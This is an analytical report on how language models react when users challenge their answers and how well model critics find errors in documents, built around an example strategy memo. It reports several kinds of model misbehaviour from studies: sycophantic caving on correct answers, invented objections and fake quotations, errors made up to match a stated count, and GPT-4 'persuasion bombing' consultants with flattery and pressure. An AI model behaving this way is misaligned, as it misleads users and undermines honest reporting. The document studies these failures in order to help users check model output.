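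Equivalently, *c*/*k* must be greater than *a*/(1 − *a*), the odds that a first answer was right. The oven maker's memo got worse because those odds were 7 to 1 and the model was only six times as likely to correct a wrong claim as to give up a right one. The same rule explains two results in the table. After "You are wrong!", Gemini 3 Pro was four times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to give up a right one, but it lost accuracy because the odds that its first answer was right were more than 5 to 1. Llama 4 Scout was more likely to give up a right answer than to correct a wrong one, but it gained accuracy because most of its first answers were wrong.

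*Room to Reconsider*, by Ook Lee of Hanyang University, applies the rule to four small open models, the largest with 8 billion parameters. They answered multiple-choice questions with four options, and Lee challenged every answer with the same line that Sharma and colleagues had used. In one test, Qwen3-4B was right 66% of the time at first, corrected 43.2% of its wrong answers and caved on 13.6% of its right ones. The change in accuracy was

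0.34 × 0.432 − 0.66 × 0.136 = 0.147 − 0.090 = 0.057

or a gain of 5.7 points. The break-even accuracy was 0.432/(0.432 + 0.136), or 76%. With the same two rates, a model that started above 76% would have lost accuracy.

In that test, the model could write up to 1,024 tokens (roughly 750 words) before giving its final answer. Lee also ran the same questions with a limit of 96 tokens (about 70 words), or 256 tokens for OLMo-2.

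| Model and question set | Limit in tokens | Right at first | Caved | Corrected | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, general knowledge | 96 | 65.8% | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 points |
| Qwen3-4B, general knowledge | 1,024 | 66.0% | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 points |
| Qwen3-8B, general knowledge | 96 | 70.2% | 13.0% | 21.8% | −2.6 points |
| Qwen3-8B, general knowledge | 1,024 | 70.5% | 12.6% | 43.1% | +3.8 points |
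| Qwen3-4B, school science | 96 | 85.9% | 3.6% | 21.3% | −0.1 points |
| Qwen3-4B, school science | 1,024 | 85.9% | 3.6% | 49.6% | +3.9 points |
| OLMo-2-7B, general knowledge | 256 | 59.0% | 16.9% | 27.3% | +1.2 points |
| OLMo-2-7B, general knowledge | 1,024 | 59.0% | 19.7% | 33.7% | +2.2 points |

For the Qwen models, longer replies turned a harmful or useless challenge into a helpful one, almost entirely by raising the correction rate. All three gains with long Qwen replies are statistically significant, but of the losses with short replies, only Qwen3-8B's is. OLMo-2's changes could be due to chance, as could its apparent loss of 1.2 points on the science questions even with long replies. Its first-answer accuracy on those questions was 76.6%, just above its break-even point of 74.2%.

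The Qwen models corrected 43% to 50% of their wrong answers. Replacing every wrong answer with one of the other three options at random would have corrected only a third, so the models must have done some useful reconsidering rather than just guessing.

Short replies may also explain part of the drop in accuracy in the 2023 experiments. Laban and colleagues limited replies to 200 tokens, and the average reply to a challenge was 67 words, so the models often wrote little or no reasoning before changing their answers.

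Polite language in a reply does not reliably show whether the model has changed its answer. OLMo-2 opened about 80% of its long replies on the general-knowledge questions with a concession such as "You're right", yet it abandoned only 20% of its right answers. A model's confidence in its first answer was a better guide, but Lee still found that Qwen3-4B abandoned 11% of the right answers in which it had been at least 90% confident.

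Making a model more stubborn can also make it less likely to correct its errors. Lee altered Qwen3-4B's internal activity so that it never abandoned a right answer, and the rate at which it corrected wrong answers fell from 13.8% to 1.5%. The model answered without written reasoning in this test. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) raises the same concern and distinguishes giving way without new information from changing an answer because of evidence. Lee also instructed Qwen3-4B to keep its answer unless it had grounds for changing it, but this made no clear difference when replies were short.

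### Missing facts and faulty reasoning

*Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026), published a month before Lee's study, reported a much less favourable result. Tran asked Qwen2.5-7B 200 trivia questions, and it got 119 right and 81 wrong. After the reply "I think that's wrong", it lost 71 of its right answers and corrected only 12 of its wrong ones, so its accuracy fell from about 60% to 30%. When asked to answer again and to change its answer only if it was sure of a mistake, it corrected none of its wrong answers.

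The two studies differ in several ways that could explain this. Tran's model gave short answers, while Lee's could write out its reasoning. A multiple-choice question also lists the right answer among its options, whereas a model that abandons a wrong trivia answer has to recall the right one without help. The studies also used different models, although both were small and came from the same developer.

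Reply length probably matters when the model can work the answer out. On school mathematics problems with short answers, Tran found that asking again fixed 14 of 188 errors. Reasoning helps less with trivia, because it can't supply a name the model can't recall. Neither study tested long replies to a bare challenge on trivia, so this explanation is a guess. Long replies don't always help. Saadat and Nemzer didn't ask for short replies in their challenges, and GPT-5.2 still abandoned more than half of its right answers after "Are you sure?"

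The same distinction applies to the errors in the oven maker's memo. If the user asks the model to recheck the €600 million market, it can multiply 3,000 by €20,000 again and find the extra zero. If the user doubts that there are 14,000 bakeries, the model can't recalculate the number, and without the trade register it may replace one wrong figure with another.

Tran also tested how models respond to evidence. After four models had repeated a wrong answer, they read one sentence retrieved from documents about the question. They corrected 67% to 76% of these errors when the sentence contained the answer, but at most 12% when it didn't. In the worst case, sentences without the answer made a model abandon 70% of its right answers. A user who pastes in a loosely related article may therefore cause more errors than they correct.

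### Naming a rival answer

Tran's model usually adopted the answer the user named. When the user said it was wrong and gave the right answer, it corrected 65 of its 81 errors. It corrected 57 when the user gave the right answer without saying the model was wrong. But when the user stated a plausible wrong answer in the same way, the model abandoned 77 of its 119 right answers, so naming a rival answer is useful mainly to users who already know the right one.

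Larger models vary much more in how they respond. Huang and Zhang tested eleven commercial models about 760,000 times, mostly on short moral dilemmas. After the model gave a verdict, the user either stated the opposite opinion or disputed the verdict without offering another. In a control, the model answered again with no objection from the user. Comparing the results with this control excludes changes that would have happened without an objection, which a simple count of changed answers would include.

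A model's susceptibility to a stated opinion hardly predicted its susceptibility to a mild dispute. Across ten of the models, the average correlation between the two was −0.01. A stated opinion made GPT-5 mini change its verdict 38 percentage points more often than in the control, but a mild dispute added only 5 points. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the opinion added 13 points and the dispute 22. A single sycophancy score for a model can therefore be misleading.

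The effects were also much larger when the model was unsure. Huang and Zhang measured how sure a model was by asking it each question 21 times beforehand. On the ten dilemmas where Claude Sonnet 5's verdicts were most evenly split, an opposing opinion raised the rate of changed verdicts by 92 percentage points, compared with 25.5 points over all 240 dilemmas. Even where all 21 verdicts had agreed, the opinion raised the rate by 17.5 points. It had little effect on Claude Opus 5, whether that model was sure or not.

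Moral dilemmas are closer to strategy than trivia is, because they require weighing competing considerations and have no answer key. Before disputing a recommendation, a user can copy part of this method by asking the same question several times in new chats. If the model sometimes recommends entering a market and sometimes advises against it, a change after an objection is weak evidence that the objection caused it.

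A rival answer can still help by introducing an idea the model missed. Dunlap, Parent and Widenhorn (2026), in *Feedback Indices to Evaluate LLM Responses to Rebuttals*, asked OpenAI models how fast a basketball reaches the bottom of a ramp. The best answer treats the ball as a rolling hollow sphere. GPT-5, set to minimal reasoning, chose that answer in only 2.5% of trials when it worked alone. The researchers then placed one answer in the chat as if GPT-5 had given it, and had the user argue for another. GPT-5 now chose the best answer 72% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from picking at random between the two. The much weaker GPT-4.1 nano did so 35% of the time, little better than chance.

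In the same way, a user who asks "Why not use a local distributor?" could improve the oven maker's memo without knowing whether a distributor is the better choice. But Dunlap and colleagues used only two physics problems, and the model must be able to judge the new option. Newer models and those that reasoned for longer generally gave in less to wrong rebuttals. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) likewise found less sycophancy in larger and reasoning-trained models when users kept pressing them over several turns.

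Less evidence comes from business tasks. *The Price of Agreement* (2026) found that disputing a model's correct answers in financial work caused low to modest drops in performance. But *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (2026) describes a study by Balakavi in which an AI agent assessed sales leads. When a sales representative with an interest in the outcome contradicted the company's records, the agent nearly always believed the representative. A manager who wants a new subsidiary could have the same influence over a model checking the memo about it.

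### Giving a reasoned counterargument

A user may also give reasons or paste in another model's argument. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) tested how well models resist plausible arguments for wrong answers. They told a model to argue for a wrong option in up to ten sentences. In a new chat, they asked the same model or another one the question. If it answered correctly, they showed it the argument and asked it to answer again. The experiment covered seven models and 2,052 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects.

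When challenged with arguments they had written themselves, the models abandoned between 17.5% (Qwen3.5-35B) and 97.3% (Llama 3.1 8B) of their right answers. GPT-5.1 abandoned 23%. The length of the argument mattered little on average, and a single sentence was usually about as damaging as ten. Telling a model that it had written the argument in an earlier session raised the rate by 7 percentage points on average, and by 19 for one small model.

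Arguments from a different model were no more persuasive on average than a model's own. Differences between the models defending their answers explained 77% of the variation in these results, while differences between the models writing the arguments explained only 12%. The models that were hardest to persuade also tended to write the most persuasive arguments for wrong answers. If a user asks a strong model to attack a weaker model's memo, the weaker model will therefore probably concede, whether or not the attack is sound.

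The rate varied widely by subject. Averaged over all seven models, it was 21% in elementary mathematics, 59% in econometrics, 66% in public relations, 75% in professional law and 81% in security studies. Nikeghbal and colleagues suggest that a model can check a mathematical argument step by step, while in subjects that need interpretation it is easier to build a plausible case for a wrong answer. Strategy analysis has more in common with the subjects that had higher rates.

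These figures probably overstate the problem for the best current models, because the researchers turned off the models' reasoning modes and two of the seven were older Llama models. The experiment also covered only answers that were right at first, so it measured how often models abandoned right answers but not how often they corrected wrong ones. Without that second rate, the break-even rule can't show whether reasoned arguments help overall.

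A model can be even more likely to give in when several objectors agree. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026), models abandoned 16% of their right answers when other models' opinions were mixed, and 63% when the other models unanimously supported a wrong answer. Unanimous support for the right answer raised the correction rate only from 33% to 52%.

### What the second answer tells the user

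Suppose the oven maker's chief executive says "I don't think that's right" and the model switches its recommendation from opening a subsidiary to staying out. The executive can't check either recommendation. The meaning of the switch depends on how that model behaves, and the test results conflict.

In Lee's test of Qwen3-4B with long replies, the model corrected about 147 wrong answers over 1,000 challenges and changed about 90 right answers to wrong ones. A changed answer was therefore more likely to be right than the original. When asked "Are you sure?", GPT-5.2 corrected 6 wrong answers and changed 72 right ones to wrong, so its original answer was much more likely to be right than the changed one.

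An unchanged answer deserves somewhat more trust in the first case. Of the answers that Qwen3-4B kept, at least 75% were right, compared with 66% of all its first answers. But some errors are very stable. Qwen2.5-7B got 81 trivia questions wrong twice, and when Tran asked them again in a new chat, the model got all 81 wrong again.

A model may also keep a recommendation because the chat already contains a detailed case for it. Huang and Zhang gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 arithmetic problems with an earlier answer and its full derivation. The derivation made the model less likely to abandon a right answer under pressure. When the researchers put an error into the derivation, the model was also less likely to abandon the wrong answer, although it still corrected many of these. A long, well-argued memo could have the same effect on the model that wrote it. A leaning the model shows with every company,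 such as its preference for differentiation, would also survive a bare challenge.

The content of the reply is more informative than whether the answer changed. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 visibly recalculated an arithmetic answer after an objection, its final answer was correct 85% to 94% of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly changed its answers without showing any new work, and after an opposing opinion it abandoned right answers more readily than wrong ones. If the model now recommends that the oven maker stay out, the executive should look for and check anything that wasn't in the first memo, such as a corrected sum or an omitted cost. If the model has only weighed the same facts differently, the executive has little reason to prefer the new recommendation.

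The executive can also test whether the model sides with the user. Dunlap and colleagues count a model as sycophantic about a pair of answers only to the extent that it gives way to the user in both directions. The executive could use two new chats, showing the model the case for entry in one and objecting that the firm should stay out, then showing it the case for staying out in the other and objecting that the firm should enter. If the model agrees with the executive both times, neither change is evidence about the market. If it recommends entry both times, the recommendation doesn't depend on what the executive seemed to want, though a model that favours expansion for every company would do the same.

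## Tests of finding errors in long documents

The oven maker's memo makes 40 claims, and its reader doesn't know which 5 are wrong. A useful critic has to pick them out from the sound ones, which is harder than disputing a single answer. The nearest tests of this skill use scientific papers, which also combine facts, calculations and inferences to support a conclusion. Papers depend less than strategies do on forecasts and the owner's priorities, so the results apply best to errors that a reader could find in the memo or its sources.

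Earlier experiments used shorter texts. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticize summaries, and its critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed. McAleese and colleagues did the same for code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). Their critic caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but it also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones. A person can therefore remove false reports from a critic's list without losing many real errors, if they know the subject well enough to judge each item.

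### Planted errors and recorded faults

Researchers score a critic either by planting errors in a sound document and checking whether the critic finds them, or by comparing its comments on a real document with faults that experts have recorded.

Planting errors gives testers a known set to score against, but the planted errors may not resemble real ones. A model usually writes them, and Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, warn that it may favour mistakes that other models notice easily. They checked 40 of their planted errors by hand and judged 33 to be genuine, 5 ambiguous and 2 not errors. Planted errors can also clash with the surrounding text. In *Beyond Imitation*, by Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026), raters saw 50 planted contradictions and thought that 34% did not fit the neighbouring sentences.

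The mix of errors in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) is also arbitrary. The paper spreads its 100 errors evenly over many categories because nobody knows how common each kind is in real papers. A critic would therefore do better or worse in practice than its score suggests, depending on how good it is at finding the common kinds.

Tests can use real faults recorded by human reviewers, but those records are incomplete. *MMReview* (Gao, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) scores models partly on how closely the weaknesses they list match those human reviewers listed for the same papers. A model gets no credit for an error the reviewers missed, and *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) cites controlled studies in which experts missed major errors. People and models also tend to comment on different things. In a comparison by Nguyen and colleagues, people wrote 39% of all comments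 but 80% of those about novelty and the paper as a whole.

Some recorded faults are visible only in hindsight. *Tree-of-Concerns* examined 50 recorded limitations that no system had found, and 42% of them depended on knowledge from outside the paper under review, such as later research. A test based on failed strategies would have the same problem, because people usually write about a strategy's faults after they know how it turned out.

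### How many errors critics find

Xi and colleagues had models insert 713 errors into machine-learning papers, each meant to invalidate one of a paper's main claims. They asked five models to point to the passages most likely to contain a major error. With ten guesses per paper, GPT 5 found 39.1% of the errors and DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 found 35.2%. Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found between 19.8% and 23.4%. With three guesses, GPT 5 found 19.2%.

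Newer models have scored much higher on other sets of planted errors. Nguyen and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 on papers from eight fields, including econometrics and genomics. It detected 59.8% of the errors when it read each paper in one pass and 71.6% when software gave it one passage at a time with a running summary of the rest. With the second method, it caught 83% of false claims and 70% of reasoning errors, but only 47% of small changes to the mathematics. GPT-5.5 was also the best system in Litvak's test on psychology papers, finding 71 of 100 errors.

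Part of the improvement comes from more generous rules. GPT-5 had ten guesses per paper, whereas GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on Litvak's ten papers, about 51 on each. Current models may still find more errors, since GPT-5.5 is no longer the newest.

Teo and colleagues compared review systems rather than models. They planted 1,164 contradictions in papers and graded each by how closely it related to the paper's main claims. Their own system, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4, found more than 70% of the contradictions in main claims, counting a contradiction as found if it was identified in any of four reviews. The next best system found about a quarter as many, partly because it used a different model. Detection generally fell as the errors moved further from the main claims. This is encouraging for readers who mainly want to know whether a recommendation holds, but an error in a minor figure deep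 in a spreadsheet can also overturn a strategy.

The same system did much worse on real errors. On papers that their authors had withdrawn, it named the stated reason in only 16% of cases, or 26% when a similar concern also counted. Many of these papers were in theoretical mathematics and physics, outside the system's main field, and some withdrawal notes were vague. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro found more than half of 29 recorded errors in equations and proofs when asked for a detailed error report. These results differ too much to predict how many of the oven maker's 5 errors a critic would find.

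Combining critics helps more in these tests than it did when models voted on answers, because an error counts as found even if only one critic catches it. Litvak's general-purpose models together found 91 of the 100 errors, and adding two commercial review tools raised the total to 93. Running the same model three times found no additional errors. But the 11 systems in Litvak's ranking made 3,641 comments, or about 364 per paper, including duplicates. A GPT-5.5 review cost about $0.30 per paper, but a person would need more than eight hours to check its 51 comments at ten minutes each.

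### Missing information and unstated assumptions

All seven errors that no system found in Litvak's test were omissions. To create one of them, Litvak deleted the details of a study's advance registration and the statement that the paper reported every measure. Without these, readers can't rule out that the researchers tried many analyses and published the most favourable one.

Models find omissions much more easily when told what to look for. In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026), four models reviewed 15 pieces of code that each lacked part of the required logic. They caught between 7% and 53% of the omissions at first, and all 15 once the researchers named the missing item. A chief executive couldn't give that hint without already knowing about the missing distributor. But a more general instruction might still expose the gap, such as asking the critic to list every way into the market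 and mark those the memo considers.

*Tree-of-Concerns* comes closest to testing for hidden assumptions. It collected 1,905 limitations in 414 papers that the authors had not acknowledged but reviewers or later papers had identified. One paper on sound synthesis, for example, presented its method as broadly applicable but tested it only on singing and single instruments. A strategy memo has the same flaw if its conclusions about a whole country rest on interviews with bakers in the capital.

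The system uses five "skeptics", each looking for one kind of weakness: scope, method, theory, reproducibility or fairness. A skeptic raises a concern and quotes evidence for it, and another model replies on the paper's behalf. The skeptic then revises or withdraws the concern, a moderator rules on it, and a final review checks its category and severity. The researchers compared this procedure with simpler ones on 100 papers, using Claude Opus 4.6 throughout.

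| Method | Recorded limitations found in the first ten concerns | Concerns that matched the record |
|---|---|---|
| One model, simple request | 18.6% | 14.4% |
| One model, told to work through all five categories | 32.6% | 22.5% |
| One general skeptic, with debate and final review | 7.6% | 24.0% |
| Five skeptics, with debate and final review | 36.1% | 40.3% |

Most of the gain in coverage came from telling the model which categories to examine. Debate with a single general skeptic found very little, partly because it raised few concerns. The full procedure's main advantage was that more of its concerns matched the record, but it cost 48 times as much as a simple request. An executive could get much of the benefit by asking one model to go through a list of categories, such as customers, competitors' reactions, cash and other ways to enter the market, though nobody has tested such a list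 on strategy memos.

The share of concerns that matched the record understates the system's accuracy, because two thirds of the unmatched concerns that the researchers checked were legitimate. Of those checked, 40% were more specific than the recorded limitation, 27% were plausible but absent from the record, 20% repeated limitations that the paper already admitted, and 13% were wrong. If the same shares held for all unmatched concerns, about 80% of all the system's concerns would be legitimate and 8% would be wrong.

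That estimate is probably optimistic, because the researchers judged their own system's output. Some of the wrong concerns arose because the system read only the first part of each paper, up to 12,000 characters. It sometimes reported that a comparison was missing when it appeared in a supplementary table. A critic of the oven maker's memo should therefore receive the whole document with its appendices. The critic's quotations should also be checked, since only 62% of the passages that the system presented as quotations appeared word for word in the paper.

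### False alarms and invented criticism

Zubeldia and colleagues filtered out low-confidence and debatable points, then found that fewer than 10% of most systems' objections to unaltered papers were clearly false. The other objections were not necessarily useful, because ambiguous ones were counted separately from false ones and a correct complaint about a typo counted as a real issue.

Objections to the mathematics were the least reliable. When the leading models made such objections, 30% were false in astrophysics papers and 67% in machine-learning papers, compared with 3% of general objections. It is therefore worth redoing a calculation before accepting a critic's correction of it.

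Readers can also find a valid objection useless. Nguyen and colleagues put their review system online and examined 283 comments that users had voted down. A model judged the likely reason for each downvote, classing 39% of the comments as false alarms, 17% as trivial, 15% as unreasonable requests for more detail, and 22% as correct points that the user had apparently dismissed. Users voted on only 2.5% of all comments, so these figures don't measure the system's overall quality.

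Invented criticism can be very specific. In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, a small model rejected a correct program on the grounds that tests had failed, but the record it cited showed that they had passed. It made this kind of mistake ten times, while two larger models never did.

A false objection damages the document only if someone acts on it. Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, traced what happened after each false objection. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered 100 olympiad mathematics problems and got 52 right. A reviewer accepted or rejected each answer and explained its decision, and Gemini then revised each rejected answer once.

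| Reviewer | Wrong answers rejected (of 48) | Right answers rejected (of 52) | Right answers after revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 52 |
| The same Gemini model | 41 | 18 | 58 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 27 | 1 | 64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 | 0 | 52 |

Gemini found the most errors when it reviewed its own work, but it also rejected 18 correct answers, sometimes for invented reasons. It ignored 15 of these false objections but acted on the other 3, which made those answers wrong. In one case, it rejected the correct answer of 17 because of an irrelevant fact about circles and changed it to 7. Llama, the weakest reviewer, raised no false alarms because it approved almost everything, often in fluent prose that just restated the solution.

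The reviewer with the highest detection rate was therefore not the most useful. gpt-oss-20b found fewer errors but was nearly always right when it objected. Its lead over self-review in final accuracy could be due to chance, but the difference in false rejections is too large to be. Technical limits cut off 16% of gpt-oss-20b's reviews, and Tanveer counted these as approvals, which may have lowered both its detection rate and its false rejections. The reviewers also saw only the last 2,000 characters of each solution, so some may have objected to steps they couldn't see.

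Models give up right answers more readily in subjects that need interpretation than in mathematics, so the proposer may be more likely to accept false objections to a strategy memo. The oven maker should check each objection before asking for a new draft, because the proposer might otherwise change a sound claim.

### Why a request for faults produces faults

A model asked to find ten faults in a document can list ten complaints even if the document has fewer faults. If a memo contains only five wrong claims, a list of ten will include at least five false alarms or repetitions.

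Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, measured how strongly models follow a stated error count. The experiment used 123 four-sentence passages, each with three to seven language errors. Yang told the models that a passage had either two more errors than it had or two fewer. The GPT and Claude models reported 3.3 to 3.7 more errors with the higher number than with the lower one, close to the full difference of four. The stated number hardly affected two Gemini models, but they also missed many errors.

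GPT-4o found one of the four errors in one passage when it wasn't told how many there were. When Yang said there were six, it reported the same error and invented five more, including four spaces that weren't in the text. Saying only that the text contained errors had little effect. But leaving out the number doesn't prevent over-reporting. When GPT-5.4 was asked only whether there were any errors, it reported seven more than the answer key listed.

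The required form of the reply can have a similar effect. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) asked five models whether programs met their requirements. The models often rejected correct programs, and did so more often when they also had to explain the problem and fix it. Under the longest set of instructions, they had to give an explanation and a fix only if they answered "no", which may have suggested that "no" was the expected answer. The programs were short, and the models included GPT-4o and others that are now old.

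Pressing for more detail can also reduce quality. When *Tree-of-Concerns* let its moderator break concerns down one more level, the share of recorded limitations found rose only from 36.1% to 37.4%. The share of concerns that matched a recorded limitation fell from 40.3% to 22.1%, because the models split already specific points into narrow or overlapping ones.

### Open-ended reviews and specific checks

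A critic asked only for a general review can pass over errors. In *ProReviewer* (2026), the best system reported only 27% of the errors planted in 115 papers. Some of the others appeared in its working notes but not in its review. Review systems that keep only their most important comments can also score badly on detection, although their shorter lists may be easier to use.

Critics usually find more errors when they are told to verify claims. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), two models found 12.1% of errors without such an instruction and 22.2% with it. Zubeldia and colleagues compared a one-sentence request for a referee's report with 978 lines of instructions on checking citations, numbers, mathematics and general consistency.

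| Planted errors found | Astrophysics, short request | Astrophysics, detailed instructions | Machine learning, short request | Machine learning, detailed instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% | 61.3% | 63.9% | 81.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7% | 53.3% | 43.9% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9% | 37.3% | 11.1% | 51.1% |

The weaker models gained most. GPT-5.5 did about as well overall with a shorter version of the instructions (68.9% in astrophysics and 76.1% in machine learning), so the full 978 lines are not necessary.

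The instructions also determined whether a critic used its tools. Zubeldia and colleagues let Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, run calculations and download papers. With the short request, it read each astrophysics paper and replied without running any code. With the detailed instructions, it wrote 21 scripts to check the papers, and its detection rate rose from 28.8% to 61.0%, but it still never downloaded a cited paper. A system that had to read the cited papers found 46.7% of the citation errors, compared with 26.7% for Claude Code. If the oven maker wants a critic to compare the memo with the trade register, it should require that step and ask to see the matching entry.

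Specific instructions don't always increase the number of false alarms. GPT-5.5 raised 131 objections to the machine-learning papers with the short request, 12 of them clearly false, and 69 with the detailed one, 9 of them clearly false. The share of clearly false objections rose from 9% to 13%, but the reader had about half as many objections to check. The detailed instructions in this test told the model how to verify a claim, whereas Jin and Chen's longer instructions only asked it to justify and repair a fault it had already alleged.

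A critic can also invent evidence that a claim is sound. *Is this Citation on Point?* examined cases in which models failed to notice that a legal citation gave the wrong page. In about two thirds of them, the model said that the page "expressly states" something that was not there. The oven maker should therefore ask for a source and an exact quotation whether the critic approves a claim or objects to it.

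## Observations of challenge in working use

In the experiments so far, researchers wrote the objections or planted the errors. People at work decide for themselves what to question and when to stop, and they rarely have a correct answer to check against. Few studies have recorded how they do this, but one followed strategy consultants.

### Consultants who questioned GPT-4

Randazzo, Joshi and colleagues examined the 4,339 prompts that BCG's consultants wrote while working on the brand case, along with GPT-4's replies. Walsh summarizes the study in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, written for MIT Sloan, where one of the researchers teaches. Some consultants checked GPT-4's facts, some pointed out inconsistencies in its analysis, and some disagreed outright. Many only asked it to clarify or justify what it had written.

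GPT-4 defended its recommendation more forcefully as the questioning went on. It first added statistics and analysis supporting its original answer. If the consultant persisted, it apologized, flattered them and promised to be transparent, but still recommended the same brand. Further questions brought a wider mix of appeals to its credibility, logic and rapport with the user. One reply told a consultant "You are correct in your assessment", while another blamed the consultant for not supplying any financial data. The researchers call this behaviour "persuasion bombing". MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* reports that GPT-4 also sent large amounts of unrequested data and analysis.

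Accounts of the study give different figures for its size. Walsh counts 72 consultants. Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, counts 244, and Skills4Good AI's *Is AI Persuasion Bombing You* gives 244 consultants and 132 attempts to check an answer. These figures are consistent if 244 consultants had GPT-4 and 72 of them challenged it, 132 times in total. This reading fits the brand case, where about two thirds of the 373 consultants had GPT-4, which is close to 244. It also fits the total of 4,339 prompts, which averages 18 each for 244 people but 60 each for 72, too many for a task that took about half an hour.

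If that is right, seven in ten consultants never challenged GPT-4, and the 72 who did averaged fewer than two attempts each. At most 30 of them could have challenged it three times or more, so the evidence for the later steps of the escalation comes from a small group. Skills4Good AI, which sells training in checking AI output, writes that GPT-4 escalated after every one of the 132 attempts, which is a stronger claim than Walsh and Stackpole make.

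The experiment assigned access to GPT-4 at random, but the consultants chose whether to challenge it. The experiment therefore had no control group to show what GPT-4 would have written without a challenge. GPT-4 may have sent consultants long, confident replies whether or not they challenged it.

A model that keeps defending its answer also doesn't necessarily persuade the user. BCG had designed the case so that GPT-4's first answer would be wrong, yet 60% to 71% of the consultants who had GPT-4 chose the right brand. Either many of them rejected its advice, or its advice wasn't always wrong. An executive would most want to know how many of the 72 challengers ended up accepting GPT-4's recommendation, but Walsh describes GPT-4's replies without reporting that number.

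Downes (2026), who writes about education and technology, doubts that the case has a correct answer and says that a business student might also defend an analysis against a professor's judgement. The doubt has some merit because, as Westenberg notes in *Heretics for Hire*, the financial data alone point to the opposite conclusion from the interviews. But 84.5% of the consultants without AI chose the answer the designers intended, so the case file as a whole seems to favour that answer clearly.

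Downes also remarks that language models imitate how people respond when told to validate an answer. A consultant who asks "Why this brand?" is asking for a defence, so it isn't surprising that GPT-4 gave one. This explains some of the exchanges, but not those in which a consultant pointed out a specific mistake.

He also objects that the study used a 2023 version of GPT-4. Newer models may be better at recognizing their mistakes, but they are also very persuasive. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations. AI systems were more persuasive than professional canvassers and world-championship debaters, even when these experts had prepared and could win £1,000 bonuses. The advantage seems to have come from supplying more information, faster. After coaching, the experts could match an AI limited to human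 speed and message length.

The systems in those experiments were trying to persuade people, so the results don't show that a current model would defend a faulty memo when the user only wants the memo checked. They do suggest that a large volume of information sways people. If the oven maker's chief executive disputes the memo, limiting the model's reply to 100 words would be sensible.

### Why some models hold firm and others give way

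In laboratory tests, models often abandon correct answers after a single sentence of doubt, whereas the consultants' GPT-4 kept its recommendation through fact-checks and open disagreement. These findings differ less than they seem to, because GPT-4 was never among the models that changed their answers most easily. When Laban and colleagues challenged it in 2023, it changed only 30% of its wrong answers.

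The objections also differed, since a scripted objection usually rejects the whole answer or names another one, while a consultant may dispute one growth rate in a long analysis. GPT-4 can then correct the growth rate and still recommend the same brand. Suppose the oven maker's chief executive points out that the market is worth €60 million, not €600 million, and the model apologizes, corrects the figure and still recommends a subsidiary. A researcher would record a correction if scoring the figure, but a refusal to change if scoring the recommendation.

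Keeping the recommendation isn't always a mistake, since a €60 million market might still support a subsidiary. But the model should carry the correction through the rest of the memo. If the sales forecast and payback period haven't changed, it has acknowledged the correction without applying it. The same thing happened in Lee's laboratory tests, where OLMo-2 began most of its replies with a concession such as "You're right" but usually kept its answer. A reply can therefore be both flattering and stubborn, and a reader who notices only its tone will misjudge what the model has done.

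The length of the exchange may also matter. *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) reports a test in which GPT-4o made a correct medical decision and then faced the same pressure for ten rounds. Simple disagreement changed the answer most often (22.7%), but the changes usually didn't last, and the answer differed from the original in only about one round on average. Naming a wrong answer changed the decision less often, but those changes lasted longer and final accuracy was the lowest, at 84.1%. The first change typically came between the fourth and sixth rounds.

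Most of the BCG consultants stopped long before that. Some might have seen GPT-4 change its answer if they had kept objecting, though the comparison is rough because GPT-4o is a different model and started with right answers. The new answer wouldn't have been more reliable, because repeating an objection gives the model no new information, and the model may switch back after another repetition.

GPT-4's own analysis was also already in the chat, which may have made it less likely to change its position, as a worked derivation did in Huang and Zhang's tests. Many models in laboratory tests had given only a short answer.

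All of these explanations fit the evidence, but nobody has tested them by replaying the consultants' conversations with scripted objections. Such a test would cost little and show whether current models behave the same way.

Whether a model is too stubborn or too compliant, its next reply is a poor guide to the truth, so the remedy for users is similar. Walsh reports the researchers' advice to check facts outside the chat and to ask for neutral, academic answers instead of confident narratives. The researchers also recommend "judge agents", separate models whose only job is to criticize another model's output. The study didn't test any of this advice.

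### Appointed critics in a search for software faults

The closest thing to a field trial of such critics is a 31-day search for faults in widely used programs and technical standards, described in *Refute-or-Promote* (Abhinav Agarwal, April 2026). Models proposed about 171 possible faults in the software, and other models tried to refute each one before Agarwal reported it to the program's maintainers. The final version of the process had four stages.

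| Stage | Who argued that the fault was real | Who or what checked it | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One model | Two critics who saw only the claim | About 63% of candidates |
| 2 | Two models | Three critics with different amounts of background, one of them a stronger model | About 42% of those left |
| 3 | Nobody | A practical test | No separate figure |
| 4 | Nobody | A critic from another developer, with a short summary | About 5 candidates |

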